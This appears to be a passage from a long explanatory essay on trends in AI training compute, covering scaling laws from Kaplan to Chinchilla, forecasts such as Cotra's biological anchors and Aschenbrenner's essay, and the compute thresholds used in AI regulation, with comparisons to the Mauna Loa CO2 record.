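In 2021, someone could have cited a doubling time for training compute of 3.4 months to raise an alarm or two years to dismiss it, and both figures came from sound calculations. Estimates over longer periods agree better. Most fits covering about a decade give a doubling time of five to six months, and plans based on that range would have worked reasonably well.

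Epoch AI suggests, with little confidence, that growth slowed because training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take time and money to build. In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that it worked. Sevilla and colleagues had listed other possible explanations, including the chip shortage that began in 2020 and large models that companies never disclosed.

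### The current figure

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fitted line has risen by a factor of about 10,000 in all, equivalent to a little under six years of fivefold annual growth.

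The figure covers "top-5" models, which are the language models in Epoch AI's database that were among the five largest by training compute when published. Epoch AI then drops models from before 2020. This left 42 models in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

The rule removes the problem with the Go programs, since they aren't language models. It also makes a falling line nearly impossible. A new model appears on the chart only if it used more training computation than the fifth-largest model so far, a threshold that never falls. If every developer switched to smaller training runs, no new points would appear and the existing line would stay where it was. The Mauna Loa record, by contrast, does show falls in carbon dioxide, as it does every summer. The rule can also leave out a leading model, such as GPT-5, which reportedly had a smaller training run than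 its predecessor.

Epoch AI's current figure is based on the top five models. Its 2024 analysis used the top ten, as does its definition of a frontier model in *Data on AI Models*. The difference probably matters little, because in the 2024 analysis Epoch AI also tried every number from 1 to 20 and found the growth rate fairly stable.

Epoch AI also checked its rate by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and projecting growth of four times a year. This predicted that the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would use 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's estimated figure is 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI had seen those later models before it settled on the rate, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have suggested growth of anywhere from about three to seven times a year. The GPT-4 estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI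 never published the number.

### How uncertain each point is

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in the database, describes methods similar to those of Amodei and Hernandez. Epoch counts operations where it can. Otherwise it estimates compute from the number of chips, the days of training and an assumed share of peak speed, now usually 30 to 50%. For undisclosed models, it may infer compute from test scores or second-hand reports. Epoch labels each record by its 90% range of error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative, so its 90% range runs from about 2 to 2,000 times GPT-3's compute.

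A carbon dioxide reading is far more precise than an estimate of training computation. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008), since updated by NOAA, puts the accuracy of the Mauna Loa measurements at better than 0.2 ppm, about a twentieth of one per cent. Staff recalibrate the analyser roughly every two weeks with five gases of known composition, and twice a day they run a cylinder of known gas through it as if it were an unknown sample. The parallel Scripps record, which has its own analyser, calibration scale and rules for choosing clean air, differed from NOAA's monthly averages by only 0.07 ppm on average from 1974 to 2019. OpenAI's two methods also agreed on AlexNet, but both relied on a single paper by its developers.

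Because the AI series grows so fast, it is fairer to compare errors by how much time each represents. At the current rate of increase, 0.2 ppm is about four weeks' growth in carbon dioxide. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months' growth in training compute, a factor of 10 is 17 months, and a factor of 31 is over two years. Those errors are large, but they are far smaller than the 10,000-fold rise, and they partly cancel out across dozens of models. They cancel less when they share a cause, such as a wrong assumption about how hard companies run their chips.

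Recent changes in the growth of training compute are much harder to detect than recent changes in the rise of CO2. NOAA has put the uncertainty in a single year's rise at Mauna Loa at 0.11 ppm, or about 4% of the recent annual rise, so scientists can tell within months whether a year was unusual. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

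## Scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

Scaling laws quantify how much better models get as training compute grows, which charts of compute alone don't show. They are the nearest thing AI has to climate sensitivity, because each one predicts how much an outcome will change for a given increase in an input. However, the outcome is training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its data and is a poor measure of harm.

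### Training loss and power laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss there is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0, and one that gave it 14% would have a loss of about 2.0. Some researchers measure loss on text held back from training. The two measures match if the model sees each training text only once.

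A power law is a formula of the form

L = k / X^α,

where L is the loss, X is an input such as the amount of data, and k and α are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log X, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So a power law looks straight on a chart with two logarithmic axes, whereas the charts of training compute had only one. On a scaling chart, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the input cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent α determines that percentage, and most of the arguments about scaling laws are about how large α is.

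### Early evidence from four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of graphics-card time at the Chinese internet company Baidu to train models in four fields. In each field they divided a large data set into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. The last column below converts the exponents of these power laws into percentages.

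| Task | Largest training set | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | 130 million tokens per language | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | 40% of a billion-word collection | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | 4% of the same collection | 0.094 | 19% |
| Recognising objects in images | 800 images of each of 1,000 kinds of object | 0.309 | 51% |
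| Transcribing speech | 11,940 hours of audio | 0.299 | 50% |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. Language had the smallest exponents, so large improvements would need far more data. Statistical theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, larger than any in the table. Changing a network's design moved the line up or down but left its slope almost unchanged.

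Hestness and colleagues also found that the power law holds for only part of the range of dataset sizes. Image models that had seen fewer than about 25 examples of each object did no better than guessing. With enough data, the researchers expected error to level off at a floor set by mislabelled examples and unpredictability in the data, though none of their real applications had reached it.

The lines are straight partly because of tuning. When large models drifted above the trend, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor training settings and looked for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but NOAA doesn't adjust its gas analyser to make CO2 readings fit the Keeling curve.

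Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size in one formula. They worked with six collections of images and three of text, and with networks of up to a few tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The core of their formula is

error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c,

where n is the amount of data, m the number of parameters and c the floor. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.40 to 1.10 for data and from 0.22 to 1.16 for model size. These are larger than Baidu's partly because the formula separates out the floor.

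Rosenfeld and colleagues then used the formula to forecast the results of larger runs. For ImageNet, a standard image collection, they fitted it only to runs with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the images. Its predictions were off by 4.5% on average, and for a collection of Wikipedia text the average error was 0.5%. Forecasts failed when there were too few small runs or when those runs did little better than guessing.

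### Kaplan's compute law

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the scaling laws that made the subject famous. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2018 compute analysis, advised them. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither of the other two inputs was holding the model back, the loss followed a power law in each input:

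- in model size, with an exponent of 0.076;
- in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095;
- in training compute, with an exponent of 0.050, provided that developers divide the compute well between a bigger model and more training.

Under the compute law, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. This relationship held over about eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that would take almost nine years.

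Because the exponent is so small, a slight change in it greatly changes the compute needed to halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the compute trend without correcting for the number of examples processed at each training step, and got 0.057. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute, a fifth as much as with the corrected fit.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." In its fits, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

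"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that it had no solid theoretical explanation for any of its laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. It compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and temperature without tracking its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of the molecules, but nobody had a comparable derivation for scaling laws. The Woods Hole group's estimate of climate sensitivity was also based on physics.

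A pure power law also cannot hold forever, because it would take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws for data and compute contradicted each other at very large scales, and concluded that the laws must break down by that point. They estimated that the conflict arose at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a loss of about 1.7, though they thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. This was far more compute than their own experiments used, but only about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, which it published four months later.

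Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added a constant to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. This constant, the irreducible loss, is the loss that even a perfect model would have. They trained Transformers on images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems, and in all four fields the loss followed a power law plus a constant. They also found that the best model size grew with compute at almost the same rate in every field, with an exponent of about 0.7. This looked like strong support for Kaplan's advice, though many of the same people did the work, using similar methods.

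### The Chinchilla correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. To find how large a model a developer should train with a fixed amount of compute, the team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can be trained on with the same compute.

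They answered in three ways. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, which produced a valley-shaped curve whose lowest point marks the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

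E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. The formula has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld's. The table compares the exponents and, for Hoffmann's three methods, the amount of text a 67-billion-parameter model should train on.

| Method | Model size grows as compute to the power | Data grows as compute to the power | Tokens for 67 billion parameters |
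|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | |

Model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, were trained on between one and two tokens per parameter.

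Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their scaling rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's training also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a smaller model and more data. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using matching settings for two models, each trained with 10²¹ FLOP. The model sized by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule reached a lower loss than the one sized by Kaplan's.

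Much of the disagreement comes from the training schedule. Developers adjust a model in large steps at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan's team planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens and used the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. At that point the model is still being adjusted in large steps, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look worse than they should have. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to rise only slowly as budgets grew. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly, so a line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

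Developers had acted on the earlier advice. Four of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann's rule, they would have had lower losses if they had been smaller and trained on more text.

### Replications, and the word "law"

DeepMind's correction also contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed DeepMind's data from its published charts and tried to repeat the formula fit. The published constants fitted the reconstructed data badly and disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods, as the 4.1 trillion tokens in the table suggest. The published uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

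This happened because the fitting program stopped before finding the best constants and DeepMind rounded them too heavily for publication. With the rounded constants, the best amount of training text for a 67-billion-parameter model is about 7.3 trillion tokens, whereas DeepMind's table, which it calculated before rounding, gives 4.1 trillion.

When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, the floor rose to 1.82 and the exponents to about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. The new fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods, so the advice still held, although the best-known constants had to be replaced. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, finding that ambiguities of as much as 15% in DeepMind's published parameter counts make little difference to the recommended ratio of text to parameters.

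Researchers are still revising the formula. Czech and colleagues reported in 2026 that the fixed-budget method has its own systematic biases. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. On one large collection of training runs, its errors for models larger than those used in the fit were about a third of those from Hoffmann's formula, though the two did about equally badly on the furthest extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates the problem to the "Rashomon effect", a statistician's term for cases where quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

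The word "law" therefore suits the overall trend better than its details. Every group has found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow together, in text, images, speech and video, and over many orders of magnitude in compute. But the exponents, the floor and the advice depend on the training recipe. A change in how researchers scheduled their training steps helped move the exponent for model size from 0.73 to 0.50, which would not happen to a physical constant. Estimates of climate sensitivity were also uncertain for decades, but that uncertainty came from the atmosphere and the oceans, whereas the error in Kaplan's advice came from how the researchers ran their experiments.

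The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also ignores the cost of using a model after training, because it only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now deliberately train some small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheap to run. An estimate of a model's training compute based on its size and this rule could therefore be far too low.

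### The effect of irreducible loss

Kaplan's law implies that a million times the compute would halve the loss. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible.

Only the part of the loss above the floor, the reducible loss, can shrink, and it shrinks faster than Kaplan's law suggests. When a developer splits compute optimally, both penalties in Hoffmann's formula fall as compute to the power of −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 with the published exponents. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the exponents from the 2024 replication. If compute grows fivefold a year, either halving would take between two and three years, whereas halving the whole loss under Kaplan's law would take almost nine.

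Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's formula can both fit the same kind of data because, over a limited range, a shallow power law looks much like a steeper one that levels off towards a floor. Researchers can't measure the floor directly, so they infer it by extending the fitted curve, and their estimate changes with the fit. Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part above the floor, is about 0.25 with DeepMind's constants and about 0.16 with the replication's. Both estimates come from the same experiments, but the second leaves over a third less room for improvement.

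### Ord's scaling paradox

People in the AI industry cited scaling laws as a reason for huge investment, but in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the laws show extremely poor returns. If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, then compute must rise as the twentieth power of the factor by which loss is reduced. In most areas of engineering, a method that scaled this badly would look hopeless. Ord was impressed by how reliably the trend continues, but a straight line on logarithmic axes makes it easy to miss how little loss falls with each increase in compute. The paradox is that AI systems nevertheless improved very quickly while developers followed this trend.

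This is partly because compute grew so fast that even poor returns added up. Algorithms also improved, which the scaling laws don't account for because they assume a fixed training method.

Ord's critics reply that loss is the wrong measure of returns, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in usefulness. One reason is that loss is averaged per token, so small differences compound over a passage. If a model's loss is 0.05 lower, it assigns a roughly 150 times higher probability to the right continuation of 100 tokens, or about 70 words.

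Chinchilla's loss on a test of general web text was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but its average score on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, was 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. When given ten worked examples, Chinchilla correctly answered 67% of the questions on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 44% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of the gain on the text tests might come from test passages that also appeared in Chinchilla's larger training set, so they put more weight on benchmarks where this was less likely.

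Similarly, Henighan and colleagues found that when they retrained their image-generating models to recognise objects, recognition kept improving with model size even after the loss on generating images had begun to level off.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but his critics are also right that it reveals little about usefulness. The irreducible loss strengthens their case, since a 3.5% cut in total loss can be a much larger cut in the part that could still improve. But their reply also weakens scaling laws as evidence. If cutting loss by a few per cent can make a model much more useful, then a law that predicts loss accurately doesn't predict usefulness. Chinchilla's scores came from testing the finished model and could not have been forecast from the formula. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point in 2020 when they warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models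 can do.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

These laws all describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into two other stages, reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. In inference, the finished model produces answers, and it uses more compute if, for example, it writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

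In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the logarithm of the compute used for answering. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders could see the trends but couldn't calculate from them.

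The shape also differs from a power law in loss. Each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of percentage points, and accuracy can't go above 100%, so the line must bend. In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the two charts and found that the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. Going from roughly 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute, and he estimated that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times the compute for the same gain. The estimate is rough because he read the values off two charts without units, for one family of models.

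Academic and industry groups have run more open experiments. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. As compute increased, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that flattened at a ceiling. Some choices of method changed only how fast a model approached the ceiling, while others raised it. With a carefully chosen recipe, the researchers could predict the results of runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours from smaller runs. This is the closest anyone has come to a Kaplan-style law for reinforcement learning, but the ceiling depends on the recipe and the task, and most other published methods did not scale so predictably.

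The results on inference compute are more mixed. Snell, Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model given more compute to answer could beat one about 14 times larger on mathematics questions that the smaller model had some chance of solving, but the extra compute made almost no difference on the hardest questions. In the same year, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt the same problems up to thousands of times. On a benchmark of real programming faults, one model fixed 16% in a single attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. Repeated attempts only help someone who can tell which one is right, which is easier for code, where tests can check the answer, than for most questions.

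The repeated attempts also show how a smooth curve can arise without any deep law behind it. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that when enough problems in a benchmark have a tiny p, the average failure rate over the whole set falls as a power law. The exponent depends on the mix of problems, so a different benchmark would give a different exponent.

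Gema and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made models less accurate on some tasks designed to expose this problem, such as simple counting questions with distracting details. In the pre-training studies, by contrast, more compute always reduced the loss when it was properly divided between model size and training data.

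## Forecasts and legal thresholds built on compute, from 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the compute trend to estimate when AI might transform the world. She could use a scaling law to predict the loss a larger training run would reach, but not how low the loss had to be for AI to have that effect. So she combined estimates of the brain's computing power, which Moravec had also used, with recent results from machine learning. Forecasters call her framework "biological anchors".

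### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to estimate the year in which a developer could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released the report in September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the numbers were still changing and asked people not to spread its charts on social media.

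She first estimated how much compute such a model would need if developers trained it with the methods of 2020. She made this estimate in six ways and gave each a weight. The table is based on a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
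| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with very long tasks | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

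The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Cotra considered the "horizon", which is how much work a model must do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, her largest source of uncertainty. She raised the lifetime estimate from a raw 10²⁷, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

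Next she estimated how fast developers would close the gap as they spent more, chips got cheaper, and better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms gives *effective compute*. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years.

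Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, 11 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 of an order of magnitude. As a rough estimate, growth at that pace would close the gap in 28 years, around 2048. Her full model spread the probability over all the anchors and allowed for the early jump in spending. It gave about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

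One reviewer of the draft compared Cotra's framework to a climate model, and extrapolating past AI performance to extrapolating past temperatures. The comparison fits the framework's structure, since Cotra separated the causes and estimated each one. But nobody could check how many FLOP a transformative model needs in the way that Charney's group could check its climate sensitivity figure against the physics of water vapour.

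### Which parameter was wrong

In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to about 2040. Her main reason was that she now set a lower requirement, a model able to automate most AI research, which she thought would quickly lead to better models. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold growth a year, an error of that size shifts the date by only about two and a half years, because it enters the calculation once.

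In 2025 John Crox compared the Bio Anchors framework with data from Epoch AI, using a 2023 version to which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses this comparison to identify where the forecast went wrong. The forecasters were roughly right about spending and chip prices, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch's figure was 200%, or a threefold gain. Over ten years that difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000.

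Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one but not on a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too slow for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for them, all between about threefold and fourfold a year.

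Altogether, Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year when the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. (Cotra's own rates after 2025 imply only about 2.5-fold.) With the corrected numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI. The crude sum above gives a similar result. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone moves its date from 2048 to about 2035, and using the full 10.7 moves it to 2031. So the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error.

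Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the method in 2021, arguing that nobody could get a good answer by averaging guesses about a process they didn't understand. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument. Its main example is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by worms and has no clear bearing on how to build a mind. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast averages in the Second Coming and an alien landing, and argues that if someone's method produces estimates like that, their cancelling out is no reason to trust what remains.

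The reply seems right about the anchors, but faster growth has made them matter less. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by an order of magnitude about every year, so it would cover the nine orders between the lifetime and long-horizon anchors in nine years instead of 23. On these figures, it passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP measured in 2020 terms, by about 2025, but no model has yet had effects like those of the Industrial Revolution. It would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2028.

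*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* also attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that reason at length before answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander agrees that this changed the trend in 2024 but thinks the effect is small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply partly agrees with him, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

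It is too early to call the corrected date a success. Alexander's evidence for 2030 is that it matches what informed people now expect, which is opinion rather than measurement. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that opinion had shaped the original date too, and pointed out that Cotra had attributed her 2022 changes mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithms existed in 2020, so Cotra had little room to adjust that input, though she had more room with the others. The episode does show that Cotra's range was too narrow, since she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now treat as typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had blamed this on her use of single values for growth rates instead of ranges.

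Some successors estimate compute requirements without reference to the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete to infer the effective compute that an automated programmer would need.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known later argument of this kind in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He considered how much the last few orders of magnitude of compute had improved AI's abilities and assumed that the next few would improve them about as much, without estimating how much compute a mind needs.

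In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by roughly 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and compared the improvement to that from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and he put the gain from better algorithms at about the same. He extended both trends to the end of 2027 and projected another three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of five. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use a computer. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that automated researchers could then rapidly produce systems far beyond human ability, that AI companies were badly protected against Chinese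 spies, and that the US government would have to take charge.

Aschenbrenner's count of gains in compute and algorithms is the measurable part of his forecast, but its reliability depends on the gain from algorithms, which outsiders have to infer by comparing models. His vertical axis is weaker, because "preschooler" and "high-schooler" aren't units, and GPT-4 could pass law exams while failing at things a child can do. He had no way to measure "unhobbling" on the same scale as compute and algorithms, although his conclusion depends on it. Ord's objection to scaling laws also applies, because equal steps in compute need not bring equal steps in ability.

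Commenters at Astral Codex Ten also debated the plain extrapolation. One had recommended the essay as an especially well-written version of the case, and another objected that it was "basically tracing a trendline" and that such predictions have a poor record. A reply said that Moore's law and solar power had followed their trendlines for decades, and that if progress was equally likely to run slower than the trend, on it or faster, AGI within five to ten years was about 66% likely. But equal chances are hard to justify when the known limits on money, chips and text all push towards slower growth. Compute had already fallen behind OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. Aschenbrenner accepted the limits and expected the rapid growth in compute to run out around the end of the decade, so he thought AGI would come either by then or considerably later.

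### Thresholds in law

While forecasters used compute to estimate dates, lawmakers began using it to decide which models to regulate. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The table compares four of the laws and orders that have used one:

| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Developers report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
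| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", so developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Developers report serious incidents, and the largest must publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

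The executive order had a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and another for data centres. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones, but President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. The European threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. California's law places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

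Compute suited lawmakers for practical reasons. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series and one of the early proposals to regulate access to compute, called it probably the easiest input to AI progress to estimate. Unlike data and algorithms, compute varies mostly in amount. A developer can also calculate a planned run's FLOP long before anyone can test the model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track. Scaling laws let regulators predict roughly how good a model will be from its compute, and a high threshold spares small firms and ordinary users.

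Caputo thought this arrangement was starting to fail. In early 2025 several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, while reasoning models were improving quickly by other means. If capability no longer followed pre-training compute, he argued, more companies could reach the frontier with runs too small to meet the thresholds. He also noted that the EU Act regulates "models", although the risk may come from systems built around them.

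*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* quotes, at second hand, an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship was above the European threshold and below the American ones. Such estimates are often off by a factor of two, however, and if the true figure were twice as high, GPT-5 would be at about the American thresholds.

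The legal texts partly address the objection. The EU Act counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, and Caputo thought that extending this to reasoning models would be difficult. But an explanatory passage in the Act includes compute used for synthetic data generation and for fine-tuning before release. California's definition expressly includes later reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to that stage. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer, and Snell and colleagues' results on mathematics questions suggest that this gap could be large.

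Defenders can also say that a threshold only has to identify which models need closer review. In Europe, the Commission can correct for models the threshold misses, since it can designate models individually and must keep the criteria up to date. This seems a reasonable defence of thresholds as a filter, though defenders who use it concede that FLOP are a poor measure of danger. Reports that scaling had ended were also premature, since xAI's Grok 4 later used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

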